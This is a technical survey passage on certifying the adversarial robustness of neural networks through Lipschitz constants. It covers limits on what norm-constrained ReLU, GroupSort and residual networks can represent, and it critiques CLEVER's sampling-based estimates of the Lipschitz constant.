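*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) showed that ReLU networks with a true Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can come arbitrarily close to any single-output function with the same bound on a closed and bounded region. But computing the true constant is NP-hard, so certifiers need networks whose constant is easy to bound. They usually get one by limiting the norm of each weight matrix, and under such limits ReLU networks can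 represent far fewer functions.

### How large a certificate could be

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, first asked how much robustness a Lipschitz constant could prove in principle. Suppose that inputs from two different classes are always more than a distance $c$ apart. Their example function equals 1 at every input of the first class and −1 at every input of the second. Its absolute value falls at a rate of $2/c$ with distance from the nearest such input, reaches 0 at a distance of $c/2$, and stays 0 everywhere else. The function's Lipschitz constant is $2/c$, so the certified radius at every input is $1/(2/c) = c/2$. With more than two classes, using one such function per class gives the same certified radius.

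Huster and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in two image datasets. The table gives the minimum distance between at least 95% of the images and the nearest image of another class, and the radius that follows from that distance.

| Norm | MNIST distance | MNIST radius | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 29.4 | 14.7 | 170.8 | 85.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 4.06 | 2.03 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
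| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

These radii were far beyond what any certifier of the time could prove. As Huster and colleagues acknowledge, the example function memorizes its inputs and would probably do badly on new images, so the table is not a realistic target for test images. The small certificates of real networks, however, point to underfitting rather than memorization. They were about as small on training images as on validation images, and extra capacity or longer training barely enlarged them.

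Their own experiments followed this pattern. They trained a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden units and a penalty on its product bound. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but then lowered accuracy and eventually stopped improving robustness, even on the training images. Adding layers helped only slightly in the $\ell_2$ norm, and the $\ell_\infty$ version was hard to train.

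### The absolute value has a product bound of at least 2

The function $|x|$ has a slope of −1 on the left and 1 on the right, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The obvious ReLU network for it is

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The first matrix is the column $(1, -1)$, with norm 1, and the second is the row $(1, 1)$, with norm 2. The product bound is therefore 2, and the certified radius is half of what the true constant would give. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network for this function has a smaller product bound, whatever its width or depth.

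Their proof tracks a quantity they call intrinsic variability, which is the total amount by which a function's slope changes from left to right, plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two far ends. For $|x|$ it is $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$.

1. Move the network's input along a straight line so that no coordinate changes faster than at a rate of 1. Each coordinate then has a constant slope of at most 1 in size, and its variability is at most $1 + 1 = 2$.
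2. A unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Its variability is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest variability in that layer. A weight matrix therefore multiplies the largest variability by at most its $\ell_\infty$ norm.
3. ReLU never increases the variability. If a function dips below zero, its slope has to turn from some negative value $a$ to a positive value $b$, a change of at least $|a| + |b|$. After ReLU the slope goes from $a$ to 0 to $b$, which is a change of exactly $|a| + |b|$. If the function stays negative all the way to one end, ReLU removes the slope there and adds a change of the same size at the kink.
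4. A network with product bound $k$ therefore has a variability of at most $2k$. Since $|x|$ has a variability of 4, $k$ must be at least 2.

The product bound becomes looser as the function oscillates more. A zigzag with $m$ corners, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each corner adds 2 to the variability and the two ends together add another 2, so the product bound is at least $m + 1$. With nine corners, the certified radius is at most a tenth of what the true constant would give.

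The semidefinite bound for two-layer networks, which covers every on-off combination of the hidden units, is tighter than the product bound on $|x|$. For the network above, the four combinations give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the semidefinite bound is 1. Huster and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with a penalty on this bound. Along one line through the input space, the network's variability was more than twice its semidefinite bound, which step 4 rules out for any network with a product bound of that size.

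But the two-layer bound also counts combinations of active units that no input produces. For example, a function might have a slope of 1 below −1, 0 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. In any two-layer ReLU network that computes this function, only units with negative incoming weights are on far to the left, and only units with positive incoming weights are on far to the right. Each group produces a slope of 1, so switching on all the units at once would give a slope of 2. The bound is therefore at least 2 for every such network, even though no input turns on all the units at once.

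On the zigzag, the two-layer bound hardly improves on the product bound. Each hidden unit changes the slope at only one point, and the size of the change is the size of the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. The $m$ corners require changes whose sizes add up to $2m$, so either the positive products or the negative ones must total at least $m$ in size. Switching on only those units gives a slope of at least $m$ in size, so the two-layer bound is at least $m$, compared with $m + 1$ for the product bound.

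### The $\ell_2$ norm needs its own argument

Huster and colleagues add that their limit carries over to $\ell_2$, because the $\ell_2$ norm of a matrix is never larger than its $\ell_\infty$ norm. The inequality is false, since the column $(1, 1)$ has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{2}$. Even if it were true, it would not extend the limit to $\ell_2$. If $\ell_2$ norms were always smaller, more networks would satisfy a given bound in $\ell_2$ than in $\ell_\infty$, so a function that no network can represent under the $\ell_\infty$ bound could still be representable under the $\ell_2$ bound.

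*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a network is linear if it meets three conditions. Every weight matrix has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1, the activation acts on each unit separately with slopes between 0 and 1, and the gradient of the single output has $\ell_2$ length 1 at almost every input.

1. Write the gradient as $w D J$, where $w$ is the last row of weights, $D$ is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes in the last hidden layer, and $J$ is the gradient of everything before it. Neither $wD$ nor $J$ can have a norm above 1, so both norms must equal 1.
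2. The row $w$ then has length 1 too, which gives
$$\|w\|_2^2 - \|wD\|_2^2 = \sum_i (1 - D_{ii}^2)\, w_i^2 = 0.$$
3. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is 0. Each unit either has a slope of 1 or has no effect on the output. The last activation therefore changes nothing, and the last two weight matrices merge into one.
4. Repeating this for each earlier layer leaves a single linear function.

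The function $|x|$ has a gradient of length 1 on both sides of 0 but is not linear, so no such ReLU network can represent it. Neumayer and colleagues sharpened the result by proving that a ReLU network with these limits has at most one linear piece with the full slope of 1, and that this holds for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p > 1$.

These theorems rule out exact representation but not close approximation. In $\ell_2$, unlike in $\ell_\infty$, depth can remove most of the loss. The input line is like a straight wire in a plane, with 0 marked on it. A layer with two units can rotate the plane without stretching it, and ReLU can then flatten everything beyond a chosen straight line onto that line. If one half of the wire sticks out past the line at an angle of 9 degrees, flattening bends the wire at 0 by 9 degrees and multiplies that half's length by $\cos 9°$, about 0.988.

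Ten such bends on each side turn both halves straight up. This shrinks each half to $0.988^{10}$, or about 0.88, of its original length, so the height above the fold is $0.88|x|$. Dividing by 0.88 in the last layer gives exactly $|x|$ on any bounded interval, with an $\ell_2$ product bound of 1.13. Using more, smaller bends brings the bound as close to 1 as desired. In $\ell_\infty$, the product bound is at least 2 at any depth, even on a bounded interval.

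Ordinary training does not seem to find such solutions easily. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with weight limits that allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the steepest slopes they observed were closer to 8. Under strict limits, up to about 10% of the units were on for every training image, which kept the gradient large but made the networks less nonlinear.

### Layers that preserve the length of the gradient

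Anil and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin because it outputs the larger and smaller value of each pair. Sorting only reorders its inputs, so it preserves the gradient's norm during backpropagation. To compute the absolute value, the first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$, MaxMin maps this to $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt{2}$, and the weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ map that to $|x|$. Both weight matrices have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, so the product bound is also 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

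One experiment compared activations by training networks with $\ell_2$ limits to make their average outputs on two probability distributions as far apart as possible. The distributions were chosen so that the best function is a cone with a slope of 1, which achieves a difference of exactly 1. The FullSort activation sorts the entire layer as one group.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
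|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, for inputs measured in any $\ell_p$ norm. The proof uses the fact that a family of such functions can approximate all the others if it is closed under taking the maximum and minimum of two members, and if it can match any two values that the Lipschitz constraint allows at any two points. Sorting the outputs of two networks gives their maximum and minimum. To combine the networks, the proof stacks their first weight matrices, which leaves the $\ell_\infty$ norm unchanged but can raise the $\ell_2$ norm from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$. The theorem therefore assumes $\ell_\infty$ limits on every matrix after the first, and Anil and colleagues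 left open whether the result holds with $\ell_2$ limits on every matrix.

In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) proved that no MaxMin network with $\ell_2$ limits can exactly represent an N-shaped function with slopes of 1, −1 and 1 and corners at −1/2 and 1/2, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. The MaxMin networks they trained on the interval from −3 to 3 did not approximate it well either. They then turned the N shape itself into an activation with two trainable corner positions. Networks with this activation can represent every piecewise linear function of one variable whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Neumayer and colleagues proposed activations with three trainable linear pieces and proved that no other activation acting on one unit at a time lets networks approximate more functions.

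Residual networks offer a way to keep ReLU. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \tau\, W^\top \max(0, Wh + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

The general rule for residual layers bounds such a layer's constant by $1 + 2 = 3$. But the layer's gradient is $I - \tau W^\top D W$, where $D$ is the diagonal on-off matrix. The eigenvalues of $\tau W^\top D W$ lie between 0 and 2, so those of the gradient lie between −1 and 1, and the layer's constant is at most 1. With $W = -1$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, a single layer computes $h + 2\max(0, -h) = |h|$. The trouble with the absolute value therefore comes from combining ReLU with limits on the weights of plain layers, not from ReLU alone.

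Murari and colleagues proved two approximation theorems for networks of such layers. In the first, networks of unlimited width and depth can approximate every single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. However, the theorem does not limit the norm of the first weight matrix and instead assumes that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which a certifier cannot read directly from the weights.

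The second theorem removes this weakness by adding linear maps with limited norms between the residual layers. Every part of the network then has an explicit limit, and together these limits guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A width of $d + 3$ is enough for $d$ input coordinates. The proof writes a piecewise linear function as a maximum of minima of linear functions, and the network evaluates the linear functions one after another. It uses $d$ units to carry a copy of the input, and the remaining three hold the next linear function, the current minimum and the largest minimum so far. Depth therefore grows with the number of linear pieces.

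For two classes, this settles the question of whether $\ell_2$-bounded ReLU networks can represent the necessary functions, because the prediction depends on a single function, the margin. Murari and colleagues left open whether networks with several outputs can have the same guarantee. Training a separate network for each class would not fully replace that guarantee, because if two scores each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, their difference may have a constant of 2, which halves the certified radius. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show that training would find good networks of this kind.

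### In $\ell_\infty$, activations on single units are not enough

Certification is harder in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) considered networks whose weight matrices have $\ell_\infty$ norms of at most 1 and whose activations act on one unit at a time, with slopes between $-1$ and $1$. These activations include the trainable ones of Neumayer and colleagues and even the absolute value. They tested such networks on logical functions whose inputs are vectors of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two different vectors are exactly 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$, so an ideal classifier has a certified radius of 1/2.

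The logical function OR is enough to show the problem. Suppose the all-zeros input has one label and each of the $d$ inputs that contain a single 1 has the other.

1. For a unit in the first layer, switching coordinate $i$ from 0 to 1 changes the weighted sum by $w_i$. Added up over all $d$ coordinates, these changes have a total size of $\sum_i |w_i|$, which is at most 1.
2. The activation cannot enlarge any of the changes, and units in later layers take weighted sums whose absolute weights again add up to at most 1. The total therefore stays at or below 1 in every layer.
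3. For the two class scores together, the total is at most 2. At least one of the $d$ inputs must therefore change the two scores by a combined amount of at most $2/d$.
4. The margin at that input and the margin at the all-zeros input add up to at most $2/d$, so one of them is at most $1/d$. In $\ell_\infty$ the certified radius is half the margin, which gives at most $1/(2d)$.

With 784 pixels the limit is about 0.0006, compared with 0.5 for an ideal classifier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on the number of ones in the input. They also showed that these networks cannot approximate the maximum of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. For some input the error is at least $\frac12 - \frac{1}{2d}$, while always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. Preserving the gradient is therefore not sufficient in $\ell_\infty$,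 since the absolute value activation preserves it and still fails.

MaxMin avoids this limit because it compares units. The larger of two values can come from one unit for some inputs and from the other for the rest, so a MaxMin layer can double the total in step 1. Reaching a total of $d$ takes about $\log_2 d$ layers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that shallower MaxMin networks cannot approximate the maximum. With 784 inputs, a nine-layer network is off by at least about a third on some input. Some other logical functions require a depth proportional to $d$. These results are consistent with the approximation theorem for GroupSort, which allows any depth, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that deep MaxMin networks are hard to train.

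A different kind of unit removes the need for depth. In an $\ell_\infty$-distance network, each unit computes $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$, the distance from its input $x$ to a stored point $w$, plus a constant $b$. If every coordinate of $w$ is $-t$ for a large enough $t$, and $b = -t$, the unit outputs the largest input coordinate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that two layers of such units can represent every logical function exactly.

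### Corners in the decision boundary

Certified radii can be too small even when a network's exact Lipschitz constant is known. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traced one cause to the shape of piecewise linear functions. For example, the decision boundary of $\max(x, y)$ is the edge of the lower left quadrant, with a corner at the origin. In the upper right quadrant, the nearest boundary point is the corner, so the points at $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary form an arc, $x^2 + y^2 = \varepsilon^2$.

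The function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius at a point is the function's absolute value there. The inputs that just reach a radius of $\varepsilon$ satisfy $\max(x, y) = \varepsilon$, which is another right-angled corner. The point $(0.9\varepsilon, 0.9\varepsilon)$ is $1.27\varepsilon$ from the boundary, but its certified radius is only $0.9\varepsilon$.

The same happens in every piecewise linear network. A certifier with a global Lipschitz constant accepts an input if its margin is at least the constant times $\varepsilon$. Since the margin is piecewise linear, the edge of the accepted region consists of flat pieces and cannot follow a curve exactly. MaxMin does not help, because it is piecewise linear too. Leino also proved that using the exact local constant over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ does not remove this limitation. It is specific to norms with curved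 balls, such as $\ell_2$. In $\ell_\infty$ a ball is a cube, so the points at a fixed distance from a flat-sided boundary also form flat pieces.

In high dimensions the effect could be large. Let $d$ perpendicular faces meet at a corner, and consider the cube of width $\varepsilon$ on the other side of it. A simple network like the one above certifies no point inside this cube at radius $\varepsilon$. Only the points within $\varepsilon$ of the corner actually lack that much robustness, and they fill a fraction

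$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2 + 1)} \cdot \left(\frac12\right)^d$$

of the cube, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions the fraction is 0.785, so the certifier wrongly rejects about a fifth of the square. In ten dimensions it is 0.0025, so almost all the rejections are wrong, and the farthest point in the cube is $3.16\varepsilon$ from the boundary. Leino presents this as a thought experiment. It measures volume, and real images may rarely lie opposite such corners.

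Extra capacity can round off the certified region without moving the boundary. Replacing $\max(x, y)$ with

$$\max\left(x,\; y,\; \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

keeps the same decision boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the upper right quadrant, the certified radius is now at least 92% of the true distance, compared with 71% before. More pieces bring it closer to 100%. When many faces meet, however, the required number of pieces grows exponentially with $d$, because every direction out of the corner needs a piece whose gradient points nearly the same way.

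Leino tested the role of capacity on two-dimensional data placed around such a corner, with a required radius of 0.5. Two MaxMin units were enough to draw a boundary at least that far from every point, but not to certify all the points. A trained network with 20 units certified more of them, and one with 200 units certified nearly all. The data left no extra margin around the corner, so even a slightly flattened arc would have left some points uncertified. The hundredfold difference in units may therefore reflect this dataset and the training method as much as what a network needs in principle. Smaller networks also tended to learn a blunter corner, so too little capacity may lower accuracy instead of leaving robust points without a certificate. Leino adds that training rounds off corners only near training inputs, so a test input near another corner may get no certificate even where the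 prediction is robust.

Lipschitz certification does not itself impose these limits. Leino proved that for any decision boundary, some function with that boundary has certified radii equal to the true $\ell_2$ distances. The function's score for the predicted class is the distance $d(x)$ to the boundary, and every other score is 0. The proof shows that every margin has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same label, their distances to the boundary differ by at most $\|x - x'\|$. If they have different labels, the line between them crosses the boundary at some point $a$. Then $d(x) + d(x') \le \|x - a\| + \|a - x'\| = \|x - x'\|$, so the margin changes by no more than the input does.

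This generalizes the signed distance function from two classes to many. In the two-class case, Murari and colleagues' second theorem shows that a deep enough network can approximate the signed distance to within any chosen error. The network's certified radii then fall short of the original distances by at most that error. The theorem does not give the number of layers required.

Leino suggests that activations that produce curves could achieve the same with fewer units if they also preserve the length of the gradient, but did not test one. The sine and cosine activation that Kuang and colleagues designed to tighten the product bound has both properties. A network would still need to produce kinks as well as curves, because distance functions have both. Inside the lower left quadrant, for example, the distance to the boundary is the smaller of $|x|$ and $|y|$, which has a kink along the diagonal.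 The plain $\max(x, y)$ already certifies the exact distance in that quadrant.

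## Estimating the local Lipschitz constant by sampling gradients

Computing a network's gradient at one input takes only a few times as long as computing its prediction, so it is practical to compute gradients at thousands of points around an input, even for networks far too large for provable bounds. Weng and colleagues introduced the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) in January 2018. It uses these gradients to estimate the local Lipschitz constant.

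### Why sampling was attractive in 2018

At the time, no provable method gave a useful radius for a large image classifier. Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound covered networks with one hidden layer, and the product bound certified almost nothing for deep networks. Exact verification was too slow for large networks. Weng and colleagues noted that Reluplex, an exact solver, could take a few hours to check one example on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units.

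Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were far beyond this range. Their inputs had 150,528 coordinates, and ResNet-50, a standard model, had 50 layers. Fast-Lip followed a few months after CLEVER, and its designers tested it on networks of at most seven layers.

Attacks did work at that scale, but Weng and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on any attack. They compared it to BLEU, which scores machine translations regardless of the system that produced them.

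### The CLEVER algorithm

For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$ and one rival class $j$, the algorithm estimates the local constant of the margin $g_j$ as follows.

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius $R = 5$ around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $g_j$ at each point by backpropagation and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
4. Repeat the first three steps 500 times. This gives 500 maxima, based on 512,000 gradients.
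5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. This distribution has an upper endpoint, and its fitted value $\hat{L}_j$ is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
6. Report the score

$$\min\left\{\frac{g_j(x)}{\hat{L}_j},\; R\right\}.$$

To get a score that covers every rival class, the algorithm repeats all six steps for each one and keeps the smallest result. The score uses the same formula as a certified radius from a local Lipschitz constant, but with an estimate of the constant instead of an upper bound.

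Computing a batch of 1,024 gradients on one graphics processor took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all ImageNet classifiers. With 500 batches, an estimate for one image and one rival class would take between 24 and 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores, and 50 batches would take between 2 and 7 minutes.

### What extreme value theory guarantees

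The largest sampled gradient can never exceed the true local constant, and it usually falls short. Step 5 tries to estimate the remaining gap from the spread of the 500 maxima. Its justification is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the largest of $n$ independent samples as $n$ grows. If some sequence of shifts and rescalings makes the distribution of this maximum converge to a non-degenerate limit (one not concentrated on a single value), the limit belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. The reverse Weibull family has the distribution function

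$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad \text{for } y \ge a,$$

where $a$ is the endpoint, $b$ sets the scale and $c$ the shape.

The theorem works well when the gradient norm is equally likely to take any value between 0 and $L$. The largest of $n$ samples is then below $L(1 - s/n)$ with probability $(1 - s/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-s}$. This limit is a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint $L$ and shape 1. With 1,024 samples, the maximum is on average 0.1% below $L$, and a good fit removes most of that error.

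Weng and colleagues argue that a network with a finite Lipschitz constant has bounded gradients, so the limiting distribution of the sampled maxima must have a finite upper endpoint, which points to the reverse Weibull family. But the maxima of a bounded quantity can also have a Gumbel limit, which has no finite endpoint. This happens when values close to the upper bound are extremely rare, for example if the probability of coming within $s$ of it is $e^{-1/s}$ for small $s$.

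For ReLU networks, the theorem does not apply at all, because of a fact that Weng and colleagues prove in their own appendix. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $U$ ReLU units and $d$ input coordinates. The units' switching boundaries cut the input space into at most

$$M = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{U}{i}$$

regions. The gradient is constant inside each region, so its norm takes at most $M$ different values. The theorem in the appendix calls the resulting distribution function piecewise linear, but its proof shows that the function is piecewise constant, like a staircase.

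Let $L$ be the largest of these values, and let $p$ be the share of the ball's volume where the gradient norm equals $L$. All $n$ samples miss this part of the ball with probability $(1-p)^n$. The distribution function of the maximum is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$ below $L$, and it jumps to 1 at $L$. Shifting and rescaling the horizontal axis does not change these heights. As $n$ grows, $(1-p)^n$ goes to 0, so any limit can only take the values 0 and 1, which makes it a degenerate limit that the theorem does not cover. The same argument applies to deeper ReLU networks, because they also have finitely many activation patterns.

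If $p$ is 1%, almost every batch contains a gradient of norm $L$, so the largest sample already gives the exact constant. If $p$ is far below one in 512,000, the samples probably contain no such gradient. A large network may have so many regions that the staircase looks smooth and a reverse Weibull curve fits the maxima well. The curve's endpoint then depends on which gradients the samples happened to include.

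Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and empirical distribution functions. Depending on the network, norm and type of target class, the test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level for 93.3% to 100% of images. They took this as validation of the fitted endpoint.

Failing to reject a distribution is weak evidence for it, and this version of the test was lenient. With parameters fixed in advance, the test would have rejected about 5% of samples even if every sample came from a reverse Weibull distribution. For most networks it rejected under 1%, which is typical when the same data are used to fit the parameters and run the test. More importantly, the test compares the fitted curve with the 500 observed maxima, so it cannot detect gradients larger than any in the sample, which are the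 ones the Lipschitz constant depends on.

### What 512,000 samples can miss

Suppose a margin has a slope of 1 in most of the ball and a slope of 100 in a region that fills one ten-millionth of its volume. All 512,000 samples miss the region with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{512{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

In that case every measured gradient is 1, as it would be if the steep region did not exist. The score can then be up to 100 times the radius that the true constant would certify. Finding the region with 95% probability would take about 30 million samples.

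In high dimensions, even a region that looks large can have almost no volume. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power $d$, so a ball with the same center and half the radius holds only $2^{-d}$ of the volume, which is about $10^{-236}$ for MNIST, where $d = 784$. Uniform samples from a ball of radius 5 therefore lie almost entirely in a thin outer shell. Among 512,000 such samples for MNIST, the closest to the center is typically about 4.9 away. For ImageNet, with 150,528 coordinates, all 512,000 almost certainly lie more than 4.999 from the center.

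In Weng and colleagues' experiments, attacks usually changed an MNIST prediction with a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm between 1 and 3, and an ImageNet prediction with one below 1. The gradients between the original and perturbed inputs matter most for robustness, but uniform sampling essentially never measures them.

In an extreme case, the score can be fifty times the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation, even if every sampled gradient is measured correctly. Suppose the margin is 1 at $x$, falls at a rate of 10 until it reaches $-1$ at a distance of 0.2, and falls at a rate of 0.1 beyond that. The minimum adversarial perturbation then has size 0.1. In 784 dimensions, all the samples land farther than 0.2 from $x$, so every sampled gradient has norm 0.1. The estimated constant is therefore 0.1, the quotient is 10, and the cap lowers the score to 5.

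Trained networks don't necessarily behave like this. Their gradients near an image may resemble those at a distance of 5, and sampling would then work reasonably well. But we cannot confirm this from the samples, because a steep function and a gentle one can have the same gradient at every sampled point.

Sampled gradients give an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant if the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The gradient norm at any point is then at most the norm at the nearest sample plus $M$ times the distance to that sample. In 784 dimensions that distance can be 4.9, so the bound is useful only if $M$ is small. It also requires a provable upper bound on $M$.

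*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a function known only at sampled inputs. Because the Lipschitz constant is a supremum over the whole input space, an incomplete sample cannot give an upper bound on it. The sample can give a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true constant with a chosen probability. Lowering that probability makes an overestimate more likely, but never certain. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, summarized the problem for CLEVER: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound."

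### Slopes between pairs of points

CLEVER was not the first method to combine sampling with extreme value theory. In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang estimated the Lipschitz constant of a function of one variable from the slopes between pairs of sampled points,

$$\frac{|h(x) - h(y)|}{\|x - y\|},$$

and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest ones. This needs no gradients, only function values.

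Weng and colleagues tested the method on eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that it greatly overestimated robustness. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer and the least likely class as the target, the method's average $\ell_2$ radius was 8.0, but an attack needed a perturbation of only 2.6. The average CLEVER score was 1.4. They left the method out of their ImageNet experiments.

A linear function shows why slopes between random points give poor estimates of the Lipschitz constant in high dimensions. If the function's gradient is $w$, its Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|_2$, so a single gradient gives the exact answer. The slope between two points is $\|w\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the line joining them. In one dimension the cosine is 1 or $-1$, but in 784 dimensions a random line is nearly perpendicular to $w$, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{784}$,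 or 1/28. Even the steepest of 512,000 random pairs reaches only about a sixth of the true constant, which makes the radius about six times too large. The results on MNIST fit this estimate. For the three networks without bounded ReLU, a capped activation described below, the slope-based radii for the least likely class were 5.7 to 7.9 times the CLEVER scores.

Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, measured this effect on ReLU networks whose constant they knew. They chose the weights so that each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. They also made the entries of these directions non-negative from the first hidden layer on, so that ReLU leaves them unchanged. This makes the product bound exact, and they set it to 1. The largest slope between random points fell further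 below 1 as the input dimension grew, while depth made little difference. Piat and colleagues warn that these networks are unusually easy for some algorithms, so the test can expose a bad method but cannot show that a method is good in general.

Theoretical results on slope-based estimates also depend heavily on dimension. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the worst case, where the function reaches its maximum slope at a single point. A good estimate then needs two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it and nearly in line with the gradient. With $n$ uniform samples in $d$ dimensions, the probability of failure is at most

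$$3\exp\left(-n\,\kappa\,\delta^{2d - 1}\right),$$

where $\delta$ reflects the allowed error and $\kappa$ depends on $d$. To keep this bound fixed, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/\delta^{2d-1}$. For $\delta = 0.1$, this factor is 1,000 in two dimensions and $10^{1567}$ in 784.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) gives a more optimistic guarantee for a method that rounds the largest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed grid. Because of the rounding, the estimate becomes a valid upper bound after finitely many random evaluations. The number needed depends on how often random pairs of points have slopes close to the maximum, which the user does not know, so the user cannot tell whether the current estimate is valid.

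### CLEVER against exact and provable constants

Jordan and Dimakis's comparison with exact constants shows that the extra samples and the fit can contribute little. On the handwritten digits, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as plain sampling but reduced the average shortfall only from 42% to 37%.

In another experiment, Jordan and Dimakis measured perturbations in the $\ell_1$ norm and found that CLEVER's estimates were 38% too low for balls of radius 0.1 and 27% too low for radius 0.2. On randomly initialized networks with 16 inputs, the estimates were 13% too low.

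On their classifiers with ten inputs, however, CLEVER's estimates were too high on average. The sampled gradient norms cannot exceed the true constant, so this error must come from the fit. The reverse Weibull family may be the cause. As its shape parameter $c$ grows, and $a$ and $b$ grow with it, the curve approaches a Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint. If the maxima roughly follow a Gumbel distribution, very different endpoints fit almost equally well, and the fitted endpoint can be far too high.

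*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with lipDT, a method whose results are guaranteed to enclose the true constant. CLEVER's estimates were almost always slightly lower, by about 1% on average. But when CLEVER was used to track a ReLU network with 3,000 units over 2,500 rounds of training, it returned about 127 at round 251 and less than 4 at every other round. Only the comparison with lipDT showed that the estimate of 127 was wrong, because the constant could in principle have jumped for one round.

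Estimating the local Lipschitz constant too low is dangerous because it can overstate the network's robustness. The resulting score may still not exceed the minimum adversarial perturbation, because slack in the margin theorem's bound can offset the error.

The Fast-Lip paper provides an example. For MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, Weng and colleagues computed the exact minimum in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and averaged the results over 100 images:

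| Network | Best certified radius | CLEVER | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |

The average score was a little over half the exact minimum and closer to it than any certificate. They concluded that CLEVER is a good estimate, though one "without certificates". Scores for individual images could still exceed the minimum, since the comparison used averages.

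On larger networks, CLEVER's advantage over the certificates looks much greater. For a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, the best certified radius was 0.008, the CLEVER score was 0.079, and the attack distance was 0.130. Nobody could compute the exact minimum adversarial distance for this network, so the score may be much more accurate than the certificate, or it may be too large.

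### Scores above the distance an attack had reached

A score is provably too high if an attack has found a smaller adversarial perturbation at the same input, but it may be too high even if it is smaller than any perturbation the attack found.

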